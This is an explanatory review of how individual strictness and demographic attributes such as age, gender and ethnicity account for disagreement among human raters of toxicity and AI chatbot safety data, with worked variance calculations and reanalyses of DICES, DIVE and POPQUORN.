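# Individual and demographic sources of disagreement among AI raters on moral and safety judgements

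## What raters judge and how they come to disagree

Raters are people who label comments, images or chatbot replies so that developers can train AI systems on the labels and test systems against them. Raters often disagree about whether the same item is toxic, offensive or unsafe. Some of this disagreement is associated with recorded attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity or country, and some is particular to the individual rater. The size of each part matters when deciding whom to recruit.

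Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification*, give the example of a comment that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow" and goes on to bet that the other person wins all sorts of people over. Their instructions define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A rater could call this comment toxic because the praise is plainly insincere and meant to belittle one person in front of others, and some people would leave after that. Another rater could let it pass because the wording contains no insult, swearing or threat, only a dry tone that is ordinary in online arguments. The definition doesn't settle the matter because both raters have to guess how "people" would react, and they may have different people in mind.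 Dutta and colleagues treat both answers as valid.

### What the labels are for

A toxicity filter learns from labelled comments how to score new ones. Perspective, a filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports that news sites, including the New York Times, used Perspective to moderate readers' comments. The raters who label the training comments therefore have some influence on what users of these sites get to read. For example, if the raters rarely labelled sarcasm as toxic, the filter will tend to give sarcastic comments low scores.

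Developers also use raters to check whether a chatbot's replies are safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a collection of deliberately provocative chatbot conversations. Raters answered a series of questions about the last reply in each conversation, and a single "Yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Two raters can therefore agree on every question except one and still reach opposite verdicts.

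A third use is preference tuning. A rater sees a request with two candidate replies and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. In one item from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) on which raters split, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other begins to list some ways. A rater who thinks that nobody should hit an animal will favour the refusal. Another may read "acceptable" as a request for something mild and find the refusal preachy.

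In all three uses, the rater may no longer write the label from scratch. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe a shift towards raters checking labels that a model has proposed. They warn that a plausible suggestion anchors the rater, which would make disagreement harder to see but not remove it.

### Five ratings, one label

An item is the single comment, image or conversation that a rater judges. The rating scale is the set of answers the rater can choose from, such as "Yes", "No" and "Unsure" in DICES, or the five steps from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic" in the large set of toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected (the Kumar data, from here on). A demographic group is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as an age band or a country. The attribute has to be recorded because nobody can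 find a difference between religious and secular raters in data with no column for religion.

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item. Individual-level data include every rating, with codes for the rater and the item. Aggregated data have one row per item, usually with the majority answer or the average. In the invented ratings below, the five middle columns are individual-level data, and the last column is all that remains after aggregation.

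| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| The "zinger" | toxic | toxic | fine | fine | toxic | toxic |
| Friendly swearing | toxic | fine | fine | fine | fine | not toxic |
| A joke about a religion | toxic | fine | fine | toxic | fine | not toxic |

The threat and the zinger receive the same label, although the raters were unanimous about one and nearly evenly divided about the other. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) illustrates this loss with a filter that should learn a split of 0.6 to 0.4 but learns 1 to 0 from the majority vote. The same loss occurs in training a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60:40 preference between two replies corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between their scores (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). A label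 that records only which reply won pushes the gap upwards without limit, as a unanimous vote would.

The majority label from a panel of five also depends partly on which raters happen to be drawn. Suppose 40 per cent of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. About 32 per cent of randomly drawn panels will include at least three of these raters and so label the comment toxic. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool will be a majority on fewer than one panel in a hundred, so even if its members all agree about an item, they will nearly always be outvoted when the rest of the pool disagrees with them.

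Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, identify a less obvious problem with majority voting. Two comments may contain the same offensive phrase but go to different groups of raters. If most raters object in one group but not in the other, the majority labels contradict each other even though every rater was consistent. Majority voting also treats a rater's judgements of different items as unrelated. In the table they are clearly related, because Rater A calls everything toxic, but the last column doesn't show this.

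### How much agreement to expect

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if ratings were matched to items at random. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

Low alpha values are common in this kind of work. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report an alpha of about 0.24 for the American part of DICES and about 0.27 for the Kumar data. The DICES figure, however, covers all 123 American raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for poor work. Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments on which people tend to disagree, so a random sample would probably have given a higher value.

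Alpha combines all the disagreement among raters into one figure, whatever its source. A panel split cleanly between two age groups can have the same alpha as one in which each rater applies their own standard, or one in which half the raters weren't paying attention. Xu and colleagues take the low alpha for the Kumar data to suggest systematic disagreement, which may be right, but alpha alone can't establish it.

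### Where disagreement can come from

Group membership gets the most attention as a possible source of disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues state that they use demographic attributes as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Someone who has often had a slur shouted at them may read it differently from someone who has only seen it in print. If members of a group tend to share such experiences, their ratings will lean the same way.

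Culture overlaps with demographics but is not the same thing. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) uses "culture" to mean the shared norms that define what a society considers harmful. Two women of the same age and ethnicity who grew up in different countries may have learned different norms, and a form that records only age, gender and ethnicity will not distinguish them.

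Ideology and moral values vary within groups and countries as well as between them. A rater who cares most about free expression will probably allow more content than one who cares most about protecting people from harm. A rater's judgement can also depend on whether they agree with the speaker. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a football example, in which a rater may find an insult to their own team toxic but not the same sort of insult to a rival team.

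Raters also differ in strictness, a general tendency to give harsher ratings than other raters across items. Rater A in the table is strict. Rater D is not strict and passes the zinger and the swearing, but objects to the joke about religion, which B, C and E all pass. This is a personal reaction to a particular item, so adjusting for D's overall strictness would not predict it. The reason might be D's faith, a relative's faith or a recent experience.

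Strictness and personal reactions are patterns in the ratings that group, culture and values may explain. If older raters are stricter on average, part of the variation in strictness is associated with age. If people react more strongly to items about their own group, some reactions that look personal are shared by other members of that group. Two analysts may therefore describe the same ratings differently, one reporting that individual strictness matters a great deal and the other that age does.

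Raters can also disagree because they read the instructions differently. Consider a comment that quotes a racist remark in order to condemn it. If the instructions don't say whether to judge the quoted words or the writer's attitude, some raters will judge the words and others the attitude, and they may choose different labels even though they agree about the comment. Raters also make careless mistakes. They misclick, rush, or scan for swear words and miss cruelty that is politely worded. Even a careful rater may label a borderline item differently on another day, which is called occasion noise.

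*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "signal" when it comes from beliefs and experience, and "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines. Zhang, Guo and colleagues propose separating the two by giving raters more context, expertise and time, which in principle should reduce the noise but leave the signal. People can rarely run that test on a finished data set. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set about reasoning on toxic comments, the raters reviewed their own disagreements and marked each as an error, a matter of subjective interpretation, or no real conflict because both answers could be right at once. This is a sensible check, but it requires a second round of work and relies on raters to admit their mistakes.

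### From group averages to individual raters

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men rate the same comment, and that 60 of the women and 50 of the men call it toxic, a difference of ten percentage points. A developer might reason that since women find the comment toxic, a particular woman will too. This is the ecological fallacy, which means inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson.

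In the example, the developer's guess would be wrong for 40 out of 100 women. A randomly chosen woman and man would give the same answer half the time, and when they disagreed, the man would be harsher in two cases out of five.

We can also express this as a share of variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If "toxic" counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the mean over all 200 people is 0.55 and the variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, which is about 1 per cent of the total. The other 99 per cent comes from disagreement within each group, among women and among men.

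A figure as low as 1 per cent is still consistent with a real difference between women's and men's ratings of the comment. If the ten-point gap exists in the population, it will keep appearing in large samples, even though gender is a poor predictor of any one person's rating. A filter trained only on men's ratings will then underestimate how many people object.

The usual remedy for an unbalanced panel is quota sampling, in which the organisers recruit until each demographic group has a preset number of raters, without selecting randomly within the group. Without older raters, a panel's labels cannot reflect how older people tend to judge, and asking for someone's age is easy, while Saakyan and colleagues point out that collecting each rater's values is costly and hard to scale. But a quota fixes only how many people come from each group, not which people. If most disagreement is within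 groups, such as among women or among Americans, two panels that fill identical quotas could still produce different labels. Whether developers should recruit by demographic quota, and on which attributes, therefore depends on how large the differences between groups are compared with the differences within them.

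## How disagreement is divided between items, groups and individuals

If everyone has rated the same comment, simple arithmetic can compare the differences between groups with the differences within them. Real data sets contain thousands of items, and each rater sees only some of them, so a rater with a high average may be strict or may have been given worse comments. Analysts separate these possibilities with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates a baseline for every rater and every item at the same time.

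### A baseline for each rater and item

In the simplest version, as Saakyan and colleagues write it, a rating has four parts:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is the rating that rater i gives to item j, and β₀ is the overall mean. The rater baseline u_i is the rater's strictness, in points above or below that mean. The item baseline v_j is how far above or below the mean the item tends to be rated, so a threat will have a high v_j. The residual ε_ij is the rest of the rating, which these three terms don't account for.

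Suppose the mean offensiveness rating is 2.0 on a five-point scale. A rater with a baseline of +0.6 reads a comment with a baseline of +0.9, so the model predicts a rating of 3.5. If she answers 5, the residual is 1.5. The comment may have mocked her home town, or she may have misclicked.

Statisticians call these baselines random intercepts. The model assumes that the rater baselines follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates its variance, which is the rater variance. It estimates an item variance in the same way. Someone who has given three harsh ratings may be strict or may have met three bad comments, so the assumption also moves their estimated baseline closer to zero than their raw average would suggest. After a hundred ratings this correction is small.

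Researchers can divide disagreement between items, groups and individuals only if different raters judge some of the same items. If every item had only one rater, researchers couldn't distinguish a harmful item from a harmless one that its rater judged harshly.

The total variance of the ratings is the sum of the item variance, the rater variance and the residual variance. Two people who rate the same item share its baseline, so their disagreement comes only from the rater variance and the residual variance. The table compares an invented example with two of the data sets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, DIVE and D3CODE. In DIVE, people judged how harmful AI-generated images were, and in D3CODE, people in 21 countries judged how offensive online comments were. The item rows for the real data include differences between topics.

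| | Invented example | DIVE | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Rater variance | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Residual variance | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Rater variance as a share of disagreement about an item | 40% | 27% | 28% |

In both real data sets, the rater variance is about as large as the item variance, so knowing who gave a rating is about as informative as knowing which image or comment it was for. The residual variance is larger than either.

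Many safety ratings are yes-or-no answers. For these, Saakyan and colleagues use a logistic version of the model, which adds the baselines in log-odds instead of rating points. On 306 of the DICES chatbot conversations, they estimate a rater variance of 3.57, or a standard deviation of about 1.9. If a rater of average strictness has a 30 per cent chance of calling a reply unsafe, a rater one standard deviation stricter has about a 74 per cent chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has about a 6 per cent chance.

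### Adding demographic terms

The rater baseline u_i doesn't explain why a rater is strict. To find out how much age, gender and ethnicity have to do with it, analysts add terms for them:

H_ij = β₀ + β_E·E_i + β_A·A_i + β_G·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

E_i, A_i and G_i record the rater's ethnicity, age band and gender, and each β is the average difference between one category and a comparison category, with the other attributes held constant. The meaning of u_i changes slightly. It is now the rater's strictness compared with other people who have the same recorded attributes. If older raters are generally stricter, the age term takes up that part, and less remains for the individual baselines to cover. The rater variance falls, and the proportional fall is the usual measure of the share explained:

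share explained = (rater variance before − rater variance after) / rater variance before

Suppose the demographic terms in the invented example lower the rater variance from 0.40 to 0.38. That reduction is 5 per cent of the rater variance (0.02/0.40), 2 per cent of the disagreement about a given item (0.02/1.0) and 1.3 per cent of all the variance in the ratings (0.02/1.5). An author could report any of these figures as "the variance explained by demographics", so a reader needs to know the denominator. In DIVE, demographics lowered the rater variance by 8.9 per cent, which is about 2.4 per cent of the disagreement about an image and 1.9 per cent of all variance.

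A variance of 0.02 between two equally large groups corresponds to an average gap of 0.28 points on the rating scale. If one group makes up only a tenth of the raters, the same gap contributes a variance of 0.007 and explains less than 2 per cent of the rater variance. A small minority can therefore differ from everyone else by as much as a large group would and hardly affect the share explained.

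Both variances in this measure are estimates, and the one from the model with more terms can be higher. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural background to a DIVE model that already contained demographics, the estimated rater variance rose by 0.27 per cent, so the decimals of a small share mean little.

### Disagreement that strictness doesn't cover

A more serious limitation is that the share explained reflects only differences in overall strictness, because the terms for age, gender and ethnicity raise or lower a person's ratings by the same amount on every item. Suppose that women rate half the items, perhaps the sexist ones, 0.5 points more harshly than men do, and the other half 0.5 points more leniently. Women and men are then equally strict on average, so gender explains none of the rater variance, even though they differ by half a point on every item.

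In the model above, that gap is part of the residual. With the invented variances, it would make up about 0.06 of the residual variance of 0.6, or a tenth. To find it, an analyst has to add an interaction term, which lets the effect of gender depend on a feature of the item, such as whether it contains a sexist slur. The analyst has to think of the feature first, and someone has to code it for every item.

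The residual also contains reactions personal to one rater, occasion noise and mistakes. The personal and shared reactions together make up the rater-by-item variance. An ordinary data set can't separate this variance from occasion noise, because each rater sees each item only once. If a normally lenient rater gives a comment a 5, only asking him again would show whether he has a settled objection or was in a bad mood that day.

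If age, gender and ethnicity explain 5 per cent of the rater variance, the other 95 per cent of the variation in raters' strictness has some other source. Groups may still react differently to particular items, and the unexplained variance isn't necessarily all personal taste.

### When a small share changes the label

Suppose that 45 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of an equally large group would call an item unsafe. Each group lies 7.5 points from the overall figure of 52.5 per cent, so group membership explains about 2.3 per cent of the variance (0.075² out of 0.525 × 0.475, calculated as for women and men earlier). Group membership is therefore a poor guide to any one person's answer, but most of the first group considers the item safe and most of the second considers it unsafe. A developer who recruited only from the first group and followed the majority would tend to release something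 that most of the second group objects to.

Both statements are true because a label usually summarises several people's answers. Individual differences partly cancel when a panel's answers are averaged, but a difference between groups doesn't cancel if all the panellists come from one group. Five raters from the 45 per cent group would label the item unsafe about 41 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for five raters from the other group. Across many such one-group panels, group membership would explain about 10 per cent of the variance in the panels' averages. With panels of fifty it would explain more than half, even if individuals' opinions stayed the same.

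You also can't tell from the share of variance explained by group membership whether the groups' majorities differ. Suppose both groups' rates were 40 points lower, so that 5 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other called the item unsafe. The gap would still be 15 points, and group membership would explain about 5 per cent of the variance, more than twice as much as before. But both groups would have a clear majority for "safe", so the label would no longer depend on which group the developer asked.

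Sometimes the group average is what the analyst wants to know. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) aims to estimate the mean rating in each demographic group, without assuming a single correct label. For this purpose the averages need to be accurate, and the wide spread within each group is mostly a reason to collect more ratings.

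### Fifty ratings from one person

The number of people sampled limits how reliable a group average is. Suppose that two women and two men each rate 500 comments, and one of the women is very strict. The women's average comes out well above the men's. Although each average is based on 1,000 ratings, the comparison involves only four people, and another pair of women could have reversed it. A model without a rater baseline treats each of the strict woman's 500 ratings as independent evidence about women.

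The invented variances show how large the error can be. If a rater judges 50 comments, the rater's average varies around the group's mean with a variance of 0.4 + 0.6/50, or 0.412. The residuals largely average out over 50 comments, but the rater's strictness doesn't, because the same person gave all 50 ratings. An analyst who assumed that the ratings were independent would calculate 1.0/50, or 0.02, which is about 20 times too small. In general, for raters who each judge m items, the factor is

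1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the rater variance as a share of disagreement about an item (0.4 here).

This affects the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated group difference and the true one due to chance in which raters took part. The standard error depends on the square root of the variance, so in this example it would be about 4.5 times too small. Many chance differences would then look statistically significant, meaning too large to be explained by chance. Collecting more ratings from the same people barely reduces the true standard error. Going from 50 to 100 comments per rater lowers it by less than 1 per cent, whereas doubling the number of raters lowers it by 29 per cent.

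Leaving each rater's baseline out of the model overstates the evidence for a group difference, though not necessarily the size of that difference. The estimated gap barely changes if everyone rates about the same number of items, but it can be wrong if a few people do most of the rating, because the model gives those people most of the weight.

### The POPQUORN ratings, analysed twice

The POPQUORN data set contains responses to several language tasks from Americans recruited to match the US population on sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 262 people to rate 50 Reddit comments each from 1 to 5, and collected 13,036 ratings. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected a rater's background to matter most for these.

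The regression by Pei and Jurgens had a baseline for each comment but none for each rater. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters gave ratings 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 points lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. Raters aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, and non-binary raters 0.24 points lower than men. All of these differences were statistically significant, but those between men and women and between levels of education were not. Pei and Jurgens concluded that a demographically balanced pool of raters is important for reducing bias in data sets.

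Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted essentially the same regression again and then added a baseline for each rater. Every significant demographic effect lost its significance. One might assume that the rater baselines had absorbed the group differences, but the estimates hardly changed:

| Compared with | Gap without rater baseline | Standard error | Gap with rater baseline | Standard error |
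|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters, with Asian raters | 0.183 | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| White raters, with Asian raters | −0.105 | 0.038 | −0.099 | 0.135 |
| Hispanic raters, with Asian raters | −0.406 | 0.078 | −0.397 | 0.279 |
| Non-binary raters, with men | −0.235 | 0.060 | −0.229 | 0.215 |
| Women, with men | −0.021 | 0.020 | −0.015 | 0.072 |

The standard errors, however, grew to about 3.6 times their former size. The square of 3.6 is roughly 13, so the 13,036 ratings held about as much information on group differences as 1,000 independent ratings. Putting 13 into the formula above, with 50 comments per rater, gives a ρ of about 0.24. This means strictness made up around a quarter of the disagreement about a comment, close to the figures for DIVE and D3CODE.

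The reanalysis removes much of the evidence for these differences, but it doesn't show that the groups are alike. With the larger standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 on a five-point scale, so the data are consistent with no difference or with a gap of half a point. The p-values for the three age bands between 25 and 39, compared with the oldest raters, were between 0.06 and 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

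The new table also doesn't test the gap between Black and White raters, which Pei and Jurgens emphasised. It compares each ethnic group with Asian raters. The panel matched the US population, so it probably included few Asian raters, which would make these comparisons imprecise. In the refitted model, Black raters are 0.29 points above White raters. If about three-quarters of the panel was White, the published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for this gap, so it would probably still be significant. This is a rough calculation that someone with the data could check quickly. The result for non-binary raters looks much weaker because, although the original p-value was about 0.0001, the standard errors imply that only seven or eight took part.

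In their main analysis of POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues used a stricter method. Their model had 455 possible effects, including features of the comments' wording and interactions between these features and the raters' attributes. They used a horseshoe prior, which shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and counted an effect only if its 90 per cent credible interval excluded zero. Seven effects met this criterion, and none was an overall difference between demographic groups. However, with so many possible effects and such strong shrinkage, the method could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

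Five of the surviving predictors were features of the wording, such as the number of hateful words. The other two were interactions. Hateful words raised the ratings of older raters more than those of younger ones, and women and men responded differently to comments that named people, such as Trump. The share explained would miss such group differences because they depend on the item. The interactions also need some caution, because Maurer and colleagues gave each rater a personal baseline but not a personal sensitivity to hateful words. If a few older raters are especially sensitive to such words, their many ratings could again count as independent evidence for the interaction.

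According to Maurer and colleagues, the regression that Kumar and colleagues ran on their toxicity ratings also had no baseline for raters or items. A later analysis by Mehrotra and colleagues also treated every rating as independent. It applied a chi-squared test to 1,000 of the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings and found that men gave higher ratings than women, 1.77 against 1.58 on average (p = 0.0099). In the full data, women rated the same comments only 0.02 points lower than men did, so the larger gap probably reflects which raters and comments happened to be in the sample.

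### Significance, size and share

The claim that "demographics matter" can mean that a gap between groups is statistically significant, that it is large or that it explains much of the variance, and one of these can be true without the others. The earlier invented example has two equal groups, 50 comments per rater and a true gap of 0.28 points, which explains 5 per cent of the rater variance. With 20 raters in each group, the standard error is about 0.20 and a gap of 0.28 would not be significant. With 100 in each group, it is about 0.09 and the gap would be clearly significant. With 1,000, it is about 0.03 and the p-value would be extremely small. The gap and its share of the variance are the same in all three cases.

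Two of the eight real data sets that Saakyan and colleagues compared show the same mismatch. In NLPositionality, a set of hate-speech ratings from about 500 raters, adding demographics to the model lowered the rater variance by 10.5 per cent, but the improvement in fit was not significant (p = 0.069). In D3CODE, which has more than 4,000 raters, adding demographics lowered the variance by 0.8 per cent, and the improvement was highly significant. Demographics therefore seem to matter more in D3CODE if judged by p-values alone, but more in NLPositionality if judged by the share of variance explained. Some of the 10.5 per cent may be chance, however, because a model with many demographic categories and few raters can always fit some pattern.

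The size of the gap between groups is often the most useful of these figures for recruiting raters, because it indicates how far a panel's average would shift if its composition changed. Significance indicates whether the gap is likely to exist, and the share of variance explained indicates how well a person's group predicts that person's ratings.

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

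Some analysts measure agreement directly instead of fitting a statistical model. They calculate how much the members of a group agree with one another, for example with Krippendorff's alpha, and compare this with how much they agree with people outside the group. The GRASP framework does this for safety ratings. If women agree with women more than they agree with men, gender is related to how people rate.

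This approach can detect the pattern that the share explained missed, in which women were half a point harsher on half the items and half a point more lenient on the rest. With the invented variances, the average squared difference between two women's ratings of the same item would be about 1.88, and between a woman's and a man's about 2.13. But both figures would be unchanged if women were half a point harsher on every item, provided the total variances stayed the same. Agreement measures can therefore show that a group shares a perspective, but not whether its members are stricter overall or object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues point out that such measures also need many raters in each group, because analysts test them by repeatedly resampling the ratings. A multilevel model can estimate the effects of several attributes together even when few raters share any particular combination.

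## Age, gender and ethnicity in safety ratings of AI output

Three to five ratings per item are too few to compare demographic groups on the same item. Researchers, mostly at Google, built two data sets that avoid this problem: DICES for chatbot conversations and DIVE for AI-generated images. Both contain dozens of ratings per item and record each rater's age, gender and ethnicity.

### The DICES conversations

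Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an undesirable or unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters excluded for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Raters' country | US and India | US |
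| Raters per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 after exclusions) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Each rater in DICES-990 saw only some of the conversations, so some raters may look stricter just because they were given worse ones. This can't happen in DICES-350, where every rater judged all 350 conversations.

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age band (Gen Z, millennial, Gen X or older) and ethnicity (Asian, Black, Latine, White). The 104 raters they kept were less balanced, with 49 Gen Z, 28 millennial and 27 older raters. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They had excluded 19 people who rushed or gave every conversation the same label. Fourteen of those excluded were men, so an almost even split by gender became 57 women and 47 men.

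Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. In DICES-350 they then answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political affiliation, and two on policy matters such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. A single "Yes" marks the reply as unsafe, whether the rater thinks it incites hatred or recommends a product. Small differences in strictness can therefore produce large differences in how many replies raters call unsafe. If the answers were independent, someone who said "Yes" to 2 per cent of the questions would call 28 per cent of the replies unsafe, and someone who said "Yes" to 4 per cent would call 48 per cent unsafe. The 24 questions in DICES-990 give a strict rater more chances to object.

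Just over 60 per cent of the overall verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and the rest "unsure". In-house safety experts were much harsher. They disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

### Strictness by ethnicity, gender and age

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a DICES conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36 per cent called this reply unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. This is plausible, but they chose the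 conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in about four of 350 conversations.

To estimate differences across all conversations, Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES samples, which gave them 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 100,000 overall verdicts. They fitted a multilevel model with a baseline for each rater and each conversation, and treated "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as three steps on one scale. The model is Bayesian, so each estimate has a 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model's assumptions hold. One version has separate terms for ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. Its estimates for ethnicity and gender were:

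| Compared with | Ratio | 95% interval | A 30% chance of "unsafe" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian raters, with White raters | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 | 12% |
| Black raters, with White raters | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 | 35% |
| Latine raters, with White raters | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 | 39% |
| Multiracial raters, with White raters | 1.33 | 0.76 to 2.37 | 40% |
| Indigenous raters, with White raters | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 | 62% |
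| South Asian raters, with White raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 | 73% |
| Women, with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 | 38% |

A ratio above 1 means harsher ratings. Homan and colleagues call these odds ratios, but they used a probit model, which is based on the normal curve, not log-odds. The last column converts the ratios on that basis. If a White rater has a 30 per cent chance of calling a reply unsafe, an otherwise similar East Asian rater has a 12 per cent chance.

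In the same model, a rater one standard deviation stricter than other raters with the same recorded attributes would have a 65 per cent chance instead of 30. The gap between women and men is about a quarter of this standard deviation in individual strictness, and the data are consistent with no gap. The gap between South Asian and White raters is more than one standard deviation, which is large for this field.

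Raters' country of residence may explain some of that gap. DICES-990 includes raters from India, but the model has no term for where a rater lives. If most of the 46 South Asian raters lived in India, the model cannot separate the effect of South Asian ethnicity from that of living in India, or of any other difference between the Indian and American rater pools.

In this model, older raters were less likely to choose "unsafe", with a ratio of 0.67 (0.61 to 0.74) for the linear trend across the three age bands. Two sentences in the paper reverse this direction, but the estimates, the plot and the discussion all show that younger raters were harsher. The effect of having no education beyond high school was uncertain, at 1.31 (0.95 to 1.78).

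### Does ethnicity matter only in combination?

Homan and colleagues nevertheless report that safety ratings don't clearly vary by ethnicity alone. They base this on a larger model in which the effect of ethnicity can depend on gender, age, education and phase. In such a model, the term for an ethnic group doesn't describe the whole group. The South Asian term, 1.27 (0.82 to 2.00), compares South Asian men with White men in the first phase of data collection only. For the third phase, which produced DICES-350, the model multiplies it by 3.31 (1.74 to 6.39). The third phase had more unsafe content, so Homan and colleagues suspect that raters of colour react more strongly to such content. But it also used a different pool of raters, which may explain the change as much as the content does.

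Ethnicity appears to have an effect of its own when the model averages over everything else, at least for East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous raters. Gender has little effect of its own. In the larger model, White women were slightly harsher than White men, at 1.27 (0.85 to 1.88).

However, the gender gap may depend on ethnicity. Multiplying the model's terms gives a ratio between women and men of about 0.6 among East Asian raters and 2.0 among South Asian raters. The evidence that the gap differs from that among White raters is stronger for East Asian raters. The interaction term, which measures this difference, is 0.47 (0.23 to 0.93) for East Asian women and 1.56 (0.87 to 2.83) for South Asian women. The second interval includes 1, so the gender gap may be the same among South Asian and White raters. The intervals for Black, Latine and Indigenous women are wide and also include 1.

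Overall, the interactions add little to prediction. Homan and colleagues estimate how well each model would predict new ratings, and adding the interactions raised this score from −47,374 to −47,349 (higher is better). They say that the models with and without interactions have roughly the same predictive power, and they value the interactions for the more detailed picture they give.

Some of that detail comes from very few people, since only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Their estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20 per cent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 per cent for extreme ones, whereas the chance for White raters rose by 11 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, but the interval around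 that estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.7. That estimate probably depends on a handful of the ten Indigenous raters.

Practically all the uncertainty in the ratio between Indigenous and White raters comes from having so few people. The reported interval is 1.24 to 4.23. With ten Indigenous raters, 48 White raters and the estimated spread in individual strictness, chance differences in who took part would alone produce an interval of about 1.2 to 4.2. For two groups of ten, a ratio would have to exceed about 2.2 to stand out from individual differences.

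### Agreement within groups in DICES

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared agreement within and between groups in DICES-350. Their group association index expresses the comparison as a ratio:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and non-members

The index compares agreement within a group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with agreement between the group and outsiders, measured by a version of alpha that only compares members with non-members. It is 1 if membership makes no difference and higher if the group is more cohesive. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the label covers dissimilar people.

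To test an index, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among the raters, kept each person's ratings together, and recalculated the index. Repeating this many times shows what values arbitrary groups of the same size would produce. Because the test treats each person as one unit, the many ratings per person don't inflate the evidence. They also tested many groups, so they applied a correction that limits the expected proportion of findings that are false.

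In DICES-350, the index did not differ significantly from 1 for any age band, for women or for men. Latine raters were the only ethnic group with a significant difference (1.14). Combining ethnicity and gender revealed more differences. White men had the highest index (1.26), followed by Latine women (1.20) and Black women (1.13), while White women (0.75) and Asian women (0.54) were well below 1. Only the index for White men remained significant after the correction.

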